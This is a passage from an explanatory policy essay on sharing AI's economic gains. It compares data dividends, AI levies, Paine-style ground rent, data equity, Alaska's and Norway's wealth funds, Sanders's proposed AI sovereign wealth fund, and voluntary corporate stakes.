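The Bot Populi essay therefore proposes a levy on commercial AI services to fund institutions such as open-access publishers, libraries, archives, public broadcasters and Wikipedia. Part of the money would go to publicly funded AI models and datasets, so that access to knowledge does not depend on a few companies. Research and open-source models would be exempt. This exemption is simple to apply because the levy is charged at the point of sale, so a university that trains a model and sells nothing owes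 nothing. According to the essay, ordinary licensing may work better for music and film, and for retrieval, where a publisher can block access to its pages.

A 1% levy on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would raise roughly $1.1 billion a year at their third-quarter rate. Wikipedia made up 3% of the text in GPT-3's training mixture. If it received 3% of the levy, it would get about $32 million a year, less than a fifth of what the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, spends. It would probably get nothing if the levy were split among registered rights holders instead.

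The editors would still receive no money, only a better-funded website. Many might prefer that, since they volunteered, but a programmer who has lost her job to a model trained partly on her free code has reason to object to a similar arrangement. Governments can also easily cut institutional funding, as happened to Spanish authors' compensation after it moved into the state budget.

### Data as labour and California's data dividend

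The idea of paying ordinary users for their data developed outside copyright law. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* that people should receive tiny payments whenever someone profits from information they supplied. In 2018 he wrote a paper with the economist Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Glen Weyl and others on whether to treat data as labour. Companies treated data as a by-product of people using free services and kept whatever they collected. If data were treated as labour, companies would pay users for it, and users would have a reason to supply better data.

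Eric Posner, a law professor, and Weyl developed the idea in *Radical Markets*, also published in 2018. They proposed data unions, which would bargain with technology companies on behalf of large numbers of users and could threaten to take millions of them off a network at once.

In February 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said in his first State of the State speech that consumers should share in the wealth their data created, and that his staff would work on a "data dividend". He gave no rate and did not say who would pay. His office never published a detailed plan, and California passed no law to create one.

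One difficulty was that the payments would have been small. Facebook earned about $112 in revenue from each user in the United States and Canada in 2018, and around 40% of its revenue was profit. If it had shared half of that profit equally, each user would have received about $22 for the year. It would also have been odd to pay the same amount to a Californian who used Facebook as little as possible to protect their privacy.

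### What simulated dividends paid

Newsom did not say in his speech how to divide the money, and many supporters assumed that people should be paid according to how useful their data was. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, simulated payments on that basis. They took ten datasets, each with between 242 and 420,000 records, used to train software on simple tasks such as predicting a person's income from census data, spotting spam or judging whether a product review was positive. For each record they estimated the leave-one-out value, which is how much the record helped or harmed the software.

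Some values were negative, because bad data makes a model worse, and nobody can send a contributor a negative cheque. The researchers tried four ways to turn the values into payments. "Shift" subtracts the lowest value from all of them, so the most harmful record gets nothing and the rest get something. "Absolute value" ignores the minus signs, on the theory that a harmful record can alert developers to a problem. "Clipping" pays nothing for harmful records. "Binning" pays the more useful half of the records twice as much as the other half. With four contributors, the rules divide the money like this:

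| Effect of the person's data on the model | Shift | Absolute value | Clipping | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| +1 | 30% | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| −2 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 17% |

Vincent and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone gets the same, to 100, when one person gets everything. US income scored 39.1. When each person supplied one record, the shift method gave almost equal payments, while the absolute value and clipping methods produced scores as high as about 80.

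The equality under shift is partly an artifact of the arithmetic. If one record does great damage and the others have effects near zero, subtracting the worst value leaves everyone else with nearly the same large number. The size of the gaps between people then depends on the worst record.

Where people could contribute many times, as with Amazon and Yelp reviews, payments under shift were about as unequal as a flat fee for each review, since a few people write most of the reviews. The researchers found that adding up each person's effects before converting them into money partly fixed this. Good and bad reviews by the same person then partly cancelled out, and the Gini index under shift never rose above 1.6.

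Three of the datasets recorded people's age and sex, and one also recorded race. The researchers compared the median payments for each pair of groups and treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, loosely following a rule in US employment law. The lower median averaged 24% of the higher one under clipping, 56% under absolute value and 70% under binning. In the census data, absolute value gave the typical man 2.5 times as much as the typical woman. Shift produced no gap on average.

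These were small, simple models from before the era of chatbots, and the researchers called the paper a working draft. The average correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.93 for the simplest models but only 0.24 for a neural network, the family that includes language models. A dividend based on such scores would pay many people the wrong amount, and some far too much.

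By 2021 Vincent and his collaborators favoured dropping individual scores. In *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity*, Vincent (2026) recalls that their 2021 report suggested a tax on companies' dependence on data as a "likely good first step", with the money going to public goods. Individual prices might still make sense in a market for new data, where pay affects what people produce. Paying people for data they supplied years ago cannot change what they supplied, so dividing the money precisely is less useful.

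The report used the number of users to estimate how much a company depends on data. This worked reasonably well for social networks and search engines, which learn from what their users do. It works less well for AI labs, because a lab can train on text scraped from the whole web and sell the result to a few thousand businesses. Vincent's newer proposal replaces user numbers with a measure of how capable a company's AI is, and lets companies reduce the tax by documenting where their data came from.

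### Charging for output and paying everyone equally

In *The AI Dividend* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the computer scientists Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier propose charging large technology companies $0.001 for every word their AI systems generate in the United States, with similar fees for images. Every few months, the Commerce Department would divide all the proceeds equally among US residents. Hobbyists and small American businesses would pay nothing. In return for the fee, companies would get a compulsory licence to train on public data, though copyright owners could still sue over output that copied their work.

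Raghavan and Schneier argue for equal shares because AI needs a wide variety of data, which makes everyone's contribution matter, and because working out who contributed to which answer would be difficult and invasive. Paying people by the word would also encourage them to produce large amounts of junk, much of it written by AI.

They expected a payment of a couple of hundred dollars a year. Paying $200 to each of 340 million residents would take $68 billion. At a tenth of a cent per word, raising that much would require 68 trillion words of AI output a year, or about 550 words a day for every resident. People may well come to use that much, but probably not with this fee added. A reader of the essay pointed out that OpenAI then charged developers about $0.002 for 750 words from its cheaper model. The fee on those words would have been 75 cents, or 375 times the price.

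A per-word fee also falls on words that nobody reads. AI systems now write long working notes before they answer, and an agent that spends a day on a software task may generate far more text than it delivers. A company could cut its bill by making its models write less, which would make them somewhat less accurate. A levy on a percentage of revenue avoids these problems. But to raise $68 billion a year from OpenAI and Anthropic alone, the rate would have to be about 63%. Even with Google and others paying, a realistic levy would raise much less than $68 billion.

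Several readers objected that people all over the world wrote the training data while only Americans would be paid. Raghavan and Schneier reply that other countries could charge for AI used within their own borders. That would work for Germany or Japan, but Kenya would collect little, because a fee on use raises the most money where there are the most paying customers, regardless of who supplied the data.

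### Thomas Paine's argument applied to data

Raghavan and Schneier still justify the equal payment on the grounds that everyone contributed. That justification fits poorly, because someone who has never written a word online gets the same amount as a prolific blogger. Supporters of a basic income have found a better one in Thomas Paine's 1797 pamphlet *Agrarian Justice*. Paine held that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone. Farmers improved the land, and since nobody could separate the improvement from the soil, private owners ended up with both. He argued that they were entitled to the improvement, but that the people they shut out had lost an inheritance.

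Paine wanted to keep farming, which fed far more people than hunting did. He proposed that landowners pay a "ground rent" into a national fund through a 10% charge on inherited property. The fund would give everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. He presented the payments as a right, arguing that civilisation should leave nobody worse off than they would have been without it.

The version for AI has these steps:

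1. The ability to earn a living by thinking is a common possession, because people acquire it through language, schooling and the work of others.
2. AI companies build products from that common stock and own them privately.
3. Those products will do intellectual work so cheaply that most people can no longer sell their own, and no comparable new jobs will appear.
4. The technology brings real gains and cannot practically be withdrawn, so the remedy is compensation.
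5. The owners therefore owe rent to everyone, and the rent should fund an equal basic income.
6. Data is a reasonable base for the rent, since nearly everyone helps to produce it and nobody can work out what one person's share is worth.

The argument depends mostly on the idea that companies have taken something. When a landowner fenced a common, the villagers' cows could no longer graze there. Data is nonrival, so everyone else can still use a novel after a lab has trained on it. The comparison with land therefore fails if data is the thing that was enclosed.

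Defenders can answer that people lose the chance to sell their skills, just as a villager lost a livelihood and not merely some grass. That loss would be real, but competition causes it, and it would be just as large if the lab had never used anyone's data. Suppose a lab hired thousands of writers and trained a model only on what they wrote for it. A translator who lost her job to that model would be as badly off as one who lost it to a model trained on the web. A tax justified by the use of common data would treat the two cases differently.

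Step 3 also assumes something about the future. If displaced workers find other work at similar pay, Paine's principle that nobody should end up worse off is satisfied, and they are owed nothing. His argument then supports compensating the people who do lose out, which is closer to social insurance than to an equal payment.

Data can also be lost when people stop producing it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that AI will worsen an "information market failure" and could cause an "ecological collapse" of shared information. If readers get answers from a chatbot, websites lose visitors, and writers lose income and contact with others who care about the subject. Some evidence of this comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Maria del Rio-Chanona and two colleagues found in 2024 that activity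 there fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had little access to it.

This is the strongest sense in which training on shared data takes something away. A programmer who does not use AI now finds fewer new answers than she otherwise would have. But this is a better argument for spending the money on sustaining the commons, such as forums and Wikipedia, than for sending everyone a cheque. Chatbot users also get something in exchange, and a programmer who finds her answer in seconds may feel no loss.

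The tax scholar Omri Marian has proposed taxing data by volume, and supporters of a data rent would apply such a charge when a company trains a model. The charge would not depend on profit, so a loss-making lab would still pay. An auditor could roughly check the volume from the computing a lab used, which rises in proportion to the number of tokens. That count includes repeats, so the law would have to specify whether a text used three times is taxed once or three times.

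A levy per gigabyte would need a very high rate to raise $68 billion. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens come to roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text. If ten labs each trained one model of that size a year, the rate would have to be about $113,000 a gigabyte, or some $45 for each book's worth of text. The charge would be far higher for video, since a single high-definition film takes up as much space as 10,000 books. Labs would respond by using less data and choosing it more carefully for quality.

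Land is different because taxing it does not reduce the amount of land, which is one reason economists have liked land taxes since the nineteenth century. If the aim is to find something scarce that a few owners control, computing power and finished models fit Paine's picture better than data does. Supporters of a data rent reply that almost everyone has a connection to data, while few people have any to chipmaking. That explains who should be paid, but a government could still raise the money by taxing something other than data.

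### Data equity and the 2021 memo

A dividend lasts only as long as a government keeps paying it. Data equity would instead make the people behind the training data part-owners, as the 2021 Anthropic memo "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers" suggested. Most of what is known about the memo comes from short passages that RadicalxChange has quoted. The group first named Dario Amodei as the author, but wrote in a later essay that it did not know who the author was. It names the other two people who made notes in the margins, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and the researcher Andy Jones.

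The memo observes that large AI companies train on the labour of scattered individuals, keep the profits, and may in the long run make that labour obsolete. It predicts that if nothing changes, the companies will become more unpopular and keep taking data, creators will try to wall off their work, and governments will crack down, probably on AI in general. RadicalxChange argues that all of this is happening in 2026, and creators' lawsuits and opt-outs are the clearest sign.

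The proposed remedy was to treat a trained model as a kind of company, with data producers as shareholders who would receive a fraction of the profits. The memo called this "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age". Companies would grant the shares voluntarily at first, then by custom, and eventually by law. RadicalxChange's earlier notice quotes Jones comparing the economics to farming and forestry, where many small suppliers provide something essential and market rules stop any one buyer from taking all the value. Amodei hoped that proposing a settlement early would prevent years of hostility.

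Shares have an advantage over a royalty when a company loses money for years before it becomes valuable. Anthropic made a loss in 2025, so a royalty on its profits would have paid nothing. But 5% of the company would have been worth about $100 billion at the $2 trillion value it briefly reached on its first day of trading. Split equally, that is $100,000 each for a million authors or $100 each for a billion people who have posted something online.

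The memo's rule requires measuring what each person supplied, so it has all the problems of attribution scores and training mixtures. Shares in a single model also raise an accounting problem. Labs replace their models every few months and use older ones to help train new ones, so a lab could reduce the profits of the model its contributors own by charging it for research that benefits its successor. Shares in the whole company would avoid this, but earlier contributors would have to accept a smaller stake each time new contributors joined.

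RadicalxChange warns against giving every citizen shares in AI companies, citing Russia in the 1990s. The government there distributed shares in state enterprises to the public, and well-connected buyers soon acquired them cheaply. The same could happen to the data equity that RadicalxChange supports. A photographer whose $100 stake pays nothing for years has good reason to sell it to an investor who offers $40. A trust that held the shares for contributors and passed on only the income would prevent this, but it would give them less control.

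Five years later, no AI company has publicly proposed data equity, and Anthropic's settlement with authors covered only piracy. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) notes that Anthropic still defended its training as fair use in its October prospectus, but warned investors that the legal question was new.

Anthropic's leaders still support sharing the gains from AI but have changed who would receive them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amodei had suggested a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and equity-sharing as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment.

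The closest thing to the memo's shares is a fund that Anthropic announced on October 18, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its shares to the fund if stockholders approve, and its board may add 2% each time the company's value grows by half above a set baseline. The money might go to nonprofits or directly to "specific populations", and the announcement gives workers affected by AI as an example. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so it would decide what recipients get, and they would hold no shares.

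## Public wealth funds and public stakes in AI companies

A public wealth fund, which many governments call a sovereign wealth fund, belongs to the public, and its returns go to the state budget or to residents. By contrast, Anthropic would own and control the fund it announced in October. Most public wealth funds began with oil, gas or land. The state buys shares, bonds and property with income from a resource that will eventually run out, and spends only part of the return each year so that people born after the resource is gone also benefit. Politicians and AI companies now propose something similar for AI, but the fund would start with shares in the AI companies themselves.

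### Alaska's fund, from royalties to cheques

Alaska owns the minerals under state land, and oil companies pay it royalties for what they extract. In 1976 Alaskans voted by about two to one to save part of this money. The state constitution requires at least 25% of mineral royalties and related income to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, and a statute raises the share to 50% for leases issued after 1979, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *The Fund*. The fund held $89.3 billion at the end of April 2026. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) put it at $91 billion in July.

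The state can invest the royalties but never spend them. Earnings that the fund has actually collected, such as dividends, rents and gains on shares it has sold, go into a separate reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority. State law limits the yearly draw to

draw = 5% × (V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + V₄ + V₅) / 5

The V's are the fund's values in the first five of the previous six fiscal years. For the year that began in July 2026, their average was $79.9 billion, so the draw is $4.0 billion. Because the draw depends on a five-year average, a 25% fall in the fund's value would cut the first affected draw by only about 5%.

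Five percent of the fund's current value is about $6,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents. The actual draw is about $5,400 per resident, but the 2026 dividend is $1,200. Most of the rest goes into the state budget, and the draw provides more than 66% of general revenue.

| Year | Draw from the fund | Dividend per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.36 billion | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $3.53 billion | $1,312 |
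| 2024 | $3.66 billion | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $3.80 billion | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $4.0 billion | $1,200 |

The draw rose every year while the dividend swung up and down, so the swings came from the legislature's decisions, not the fund's investments. In 2022, when oil prices were high, the legislature added a one-off payment for energy costs.

The legislature has this freedom because the constitution does not mention a dividend. A 1982 statute created it and set a formula for its size. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's dividend money, and state senator Bill Wielechowski sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the state in 2017. *AIDEA appropriations* (Walsh, 2026), a memo from the legislature's lawyers, explains that Alaska's constitution generally forbids statutes that reserve state revenue for one purpose. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative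 funding" with every other programme.

Alaska's dividend competes with other state spending. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, the operating budget included $685 million for dividends, while the capital budget, which pays for roads and buildings, was $180 million. A full dividend under the old formula would cost about $1.6 billion. These figures come from *Fiscal Policy* (Johnston, 2026), which summarises a debate in Anchorage where four of the five speakers wanted to change or pause the dividend. Carolyn Hall, a state representative, would stop it until Alaska can afford it alongside schools and public safety. Will Stapp, the only speaker who defended it, said it restrains the legislature because voters can see that every new programme comes out of their pockets. Wyoming, which sends no cheques and spends its fund's returns on state services, does not have this dispute each year.

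### Work, poverty and inequality in Alaska

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether Alaska's dividend makes people stop working. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had closely followed Alaska's before the payments began in 1982. Afterwards, the share of Alaskans with a job stayed about the same as in the mix, while the share working part time was 1.8 percentage points higher, an increase of 17%. They argue that some people worked fewer hours, but that spending from the dividend created jobs in local businesses. The dividend's effect is hard to separate from those of the state's oil boom and the abolition of its income tax around 1980. A later study of monthly survey data, by Brett Bibler, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer, also found that the dividend led some people to work less and created jobs, with a small net fall in work.

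The evidence on poverty is clearer. In 2016, Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage calculated household incomes with and without the dividend and estimated that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans a year above the poverty line. That fits the roughly 20% reduction that Hall cited in Anchorage. But their method counts the dividend as income and assumes everything else stays the same, so it leaves out what poor households would have gained if the state had spent the money on clinics or on keeping other charges low.

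An equal payment should also reduce inequality a little. If everyone's income rises by d, the Gini index changes from G to G × m / (m + d), where m is average income. With an average of $70,000 and a dividend of $1,000, an index of 43 falls to about 42.4. But Kate Kozminski and Jungho Baek found in 2017, using yearly state data, that higher dividends were associated with more inequality over time. Perhaps richer households invest the money and poorer ones spend it on bills, though a few decades of data from one state are not enough to be sure.

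All these studies concern payments of one or two thousand dollars, so they are a reasonable guide to a small AI dividend but a poor one to a payment large enough to live on.

### Norway's rule and its limits

Norway puts the state's net income from petroleum into its Government Pension Fund Global. That income includes revenue from a high special tax on oil companies, the state's own shares in oil fields, and dividends from the oil company Equinor. The fund dates from 1990 and is now worth well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to the British magazine Prospect.

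Since 2001 Norwegian governments have followed a rule that, over time, the budget should use only the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated that return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The rule is a political commitment and allows more spending in a recession. Alaska's 5% draw may be too high by comparison. Johnston reports data that the Permanent Fund's own consultant gave to state senators, in which a 5% draw would have exceeded returns after inflation in 14 of 30 five-year periods.

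Three per cent of the fund's $390,000 per citizen is about $11,700 a year, so Norway could send each citizen a cheque nearly ten times the size of Alaska's. Instead, the money goes into the general budget and helps pay for health care, schools and pensions. Paying it out as cash would mean cutting those services or raising taxes, and would add a lot of spending to a small economy. Norwegians benefit when they are ill or old or have children at school, so the money is shared out more by need than equally.

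The fund buys shares only outside Norway and may not own more than 10% of a company's votes. An independent Council on Ethics recommends which companies to exclude, and the central bank decides. The fund excludes makers of nuclear weapons and tobacco, companies that depend heavily on coal, and companies responsible for serious human rights abuses. In November 2025 parliament suspended new ethical exclusions pending a review of the rules, partly because ministers feared that the fund, though it has small stakes in thousands of companies, might have to sell its large holdings in American technology companies.

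### Sanders's bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in June 2026. It would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The tax would therefore apply to Nvidia and the cloud companies as well as AI labs, but not to employers that only use AI to save on wages.

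Companies would pay in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury half the company. A lab with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10% would own 5%. The fund would receive half of every class of share, so a founder who controlled 60% of the votes through special shares would end up with 30%. Companies that also do other business would first have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

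Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They could not own shares in AI companies while in office, or work for one for five years afterwards. The commission would cast all the fund's votes, publish how it voted, and appoint as many directors to each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the company's profits.

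Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs, on payments to residents and on health care, education and housing. Sanders's office published a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* that values the fund at $7 trillion and promises a first payment of more than $1,000 a person. The sum is right:

$7 trillion × 5% ÷ 340 million people = about $1,030

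If share prices were a quarter lower, the fund would be worth $5.25 trillion and the payment would be about $770. The bill averages the fund's value over only twelve months, so a crash would cut payments much faster than in Alaska. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes American share valuations in August as historically high and notes that earlier investment booms, from canals to the internet, often ended in a slump.

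The payment would also reach $1,030 only if Congress spent the whole 5% on cheques and nothing on the health care, education and housing the same money is supposed to support. In the last fiscal year Alaska used about 18% of its draw for dividends. At that share, Sanders's payment would be about $185. The bill only authorises spending, so Congress would have to approve the money each year, and Americans would have no firmer right to the payment than Alaskans have to their dividend.

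### Finding $350 billion in cash

Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares. Sanders said the money would come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). For the fund to collect $350 billion on its half of the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total, because private shareholders would receive the same amount per share. All S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Nvidia earns about $260 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate, but OpenAI still loses money and Anthropic is only close to breaking even on its operations.

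The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz devised the tax on which Sanders based his bill. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they expect the fund to sell shares regularly and mention borrowing against them too. Selling would raise cash, but each sale would reduce the public's stake, as Avi-Yonah points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake in each company would shrink from 50% to about 30% after ten years. Private investors would also have to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of shares a year. The commission could instead use its votes to force companies to pay dividends, but a lab that loses money would have to borrow or spend less on computers to pay them.

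The government might not need the money immediately. If AI companies become as profitable as their share prices imply, they will pay dividends, and a fund that had waited to make payments would be richer. Payments of $1,000 from the first year are the least realistic part of the plan.

### Whether the public has a claim to the shares

Alaska and Norway own their oil, but the US government does not own OpenAI. In the blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) argues that AI companies are too different from oil for a fund of this kind. The bill's opening findings, however, call AI a public resource because its value comes from books, songs, code and conversations that people produced over generations. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that models would be worthless without the public's data.

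That is the common inheritance argument again. Models would also be "worthless" without chips or electricity, but the suppliers of those are paid for what they sell and get no right to half the company. The argument supports some public share, but it gives no reason to choose 50% over 5% or 20%.

Avi-Yonah reports a better defence, from the economist Dean Baker, that does not depend on who owns the data. The government already takes 21% of corporate profits, which makes it something like a silent partner. If it took 21% of the shares instead, companies could no longer report large profits to shareholders and small ones to the tax office. But Sanders's tax would come on top of the corporate tax. A company would pay 21% of its profits in tax and owe the fund half of the remaining 79%, so the public's total share would be about 60%.

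Companies or their shareholders would probably challenge a tax collected in shares in court. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. They argue that if a state can collect a tax in shells, Congress can collect one in shares. But Maryland took a tenth of the shells, and shares, unlike shells, carry votes. A court might see the transfer of half a company, with seats on its board, as a taking of property rather than a tax.

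### One industry and one owner

Alaska and Norway turned income from one industry into shares in thousands of companies across many industries. Sanders's fund would hold only shares in AI companies, so it would shrink if the industry disappointed. According to Sanders's summary, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. That is true, since the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but residents who had come to rely on the fund's payments would still lose them.

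One advantage of concentrating a fund in AI shares is that they would probably do best if AI replaced many workers, so payments would rise just when people needed them. Payments from a fund of ordinary shares might not. But this works only if AI companies keep the gains. If competition drives down the price of AI, employers and their customers will keep the savings, AI shares will fall, and the call-centre worker will still have lost her job. The payments would be small next to lost wages anyway. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, and $350 billion is about 3% of that.

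The government would also regulate the companies it half owned. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, warned in The Financial Express that officials would come to care more about the return on the investment than about protecting the public. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a government with such a stake would make sure the companies never failed. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also warned against nationalisation. Norway shows that even mild pressure can matter. It has strong environmental policies at home but still issues licences for oil and gas in the Arctic, which Prospect attributes to the income they bring.

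Sanders replies that the public needs the power to stop harmful decisions, and that votes would provide it. The bill bars the fund from rescuing failing AI companies and lets its directors put safety ahead of profit. Avi-Yonah, who thinks advanced AI could do enormous damage, would go further and give the government a "golden share", a single share with the power to overrule the company. He sees control as the main reason for the scheme and revenue as a weaker one.

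The commissioners may well behave as the bill intends, but voters are harder to insulate from the fund's financial interest in AI companies. If a safety rule cut AI share prices by 10%, a family of four would lose about $400 a year, and voters would complain to politicians. Stapp told the Anchorage audience that some constituents had sent violent messages after he voted for a dividend of $1,500, which was more than Alaskans eventually got. Norway largely avoids this problem by owning small stakes in foreign companies that other governments regulate. An American fund could copy part of this approach by holding non-voting shares in a wide range of companies, but it would then lose the control that Sanders wants most.

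### Avoiding the tax

The bill calls the transfer a one-time tax, but a company that later issued new shares would have to give the fund an equal number for free. If a lab sold $10 billion of new shares to build data centres, its value would rise by $10 billion, and half of that increase would belong to the fund. In effect, private shareholders would lose 50 cents of each dollar they put in. This would hurt OpenAI, which loses money and depends on new investment, much more than Nvidia, which can pay for expansion out of profit. Google's AI business would face the same problem as OpenAI once the bill had cut it off from the profits of search advertising. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, because loans don't involve issuing shares.

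Some companies might leave the country. The bill would still treat a company as American if it moved abroad but kept mostly the same shareholders, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60% instead of 50%, and business customers that spend more than about $25 million a year on AI would have to report their purchases to the tax authorities. These rules would make it pointless to move only on paper. They would do much less to stop researchers from founding a lab in London or Singapore, or investors from choosing to fund one there because nobody would take half. An American company with $190 million in AI revenue would also have reason to stay small or sell itself to a larger one.

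### People outside the United States

The bill's findings credit AI's value to "humanity", but its payments, like Raghavan and Schneier's dividend, go only to people in the United States. Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the tax as partly compensation for data that companies took. That reasoning seems to also cover a Kenyan who wrote Wikipedia articles or labelled training data.

Defenders can reply that Congress answers to Americans and that other countries can set up their own funds, but Kenya cannot tax the shares of American companies. Rich countries can at least buy them. Norway's fund already holds a small part of almost every large listed company, so Norwegians earn something from Nvidia's success. Sanders's tax would halve Norway's stake in every company it covered, along with the stakes of foreign and American pension funds.

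### Voluntary stakes

The main alternative to a tax is for companies to give shares away. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In early July it was in preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of the company, and it wanted other labs to do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI was then worth about $850 billion (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), so a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or $125 for each US resident. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, each resident would get about $6 a year. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the yearly payment would still be only about $100.

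President Trump likes the general idea. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that in June he told reporters the American public could become a partner in the AI companies, and said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on the economics. Fortune (2026) reported that people in the industry guessed at gifts of 1% to 5%. Since January 2025 Trump's administration has made about 30 deals worth $27 billion, including one for a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, whose shares had risen nearly 400% by July. But the government's income from these stakes isn't set aside for any particular purpose, as Schena notes, and no rule would send the income from AI shares to residents or to workers who lose their jobs.

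Gifts of shares raise fewer legal problems than a tax, since a company can't complain that the government seized what it offered, but the company may expect something in return. When OpenAI made its offer, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. Investors told Axios that the plan looked like public relations or a bid for political favour. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call such deals a form of corruption, and expect them to produce non-voting shares that a later administration could give up. Even a willing government would probably need a new law to accept the shares, because its Intel stake relied on an existing subsidy programme for chipmakers.

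Anthropic has supported national funds with stakes in AI and "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments before they lose income, with priority for workers exposed to AI. Its own fund is smaller but more definite. Together with the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations, the fund would direct about 20% of the company to public purposes, according to *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026). Within days, Elon Musk promised SpaceX shares to American children. Diamandis calculates that Musk's gift and Anthropic's fund together equal about two days of US wages.

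**Accounts for children.** Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, came up with the idea that became Trump Accounts, in which the Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028, according to Pirate Wires. He wants employers and wealthy donors to add money to the accounts, and has not proposed a separate public stake in AI companies. Bennett (2026) reported in *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts* that in July Gerstner predicted more than $100 billion in private commitments within a year. Spread over about 73 million children, that would be about $1,400 each.

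The 2025 law requires the accounts to hold low-cost funds that track a broad index of mostly American companies. Children own AI companies only as part of the whole market, which limits their losses if AI shares collapse. Each child owns the account, so the money doesn't depend on a yearly vote by the legislature, as it does in Alaska. The Treasury makes deposits only for children born from 2025 through 2028, and the accounts do nothing for a 50-year-old translator who loses work to AI. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, proposes accounts of technology shares for adults to fill that gap.

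| Proposal | Public stake | Who would benefit | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50%, compulsory, with votes | Everyone in the United States | Not passed; lapses when this Congress ends in January |
| OpenAI's offer | 5%, voluntary | American households, by a method still open | Early talks in July; no deal announced |
| Trump's partnership idea | Voluntary, size open | "The American public" | No published plan |
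| Anthropic's own fund | None; the company would hold 5% of its shares | Nonprofits or groups such as affected workers | Announced in October, subject to stockholders' approval |
| Gerstner's accounts | None; children own index funds | Children, with $1,000 from the Treasury for those born 2025 to 2028 | In operation |

Schena reports that about seven in ten Americans said in a June survey that AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a public fund. Roll Call judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and he would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Voters who support the idea have not yet had to choose between receiving cheques and funding public services such as schools.

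## Taxes and social insurance

Social insurance, which the government funds through taxes, pays people when they lose a job or income. A public wealth fund pays out when its investments do well, which may not be when a particular worker needs the money.

### Why taxes on work may raise less

About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood. If the $2 million that the firm in the earlier example spent on call-centre work was all wages, payroll and income taxes on it would come to roughly $450,000. Switching to a $500,000 AI service gives the firm $1.5 million of extra profit, on which the 21% corporate tax is $315,000. The AI company may owe nothing. Its suppliers and the firm's shareholders might pay some tax later, but the Treasury initially collects about 30% less.

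For the whole economy, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on wages could ever raise as a share of output:

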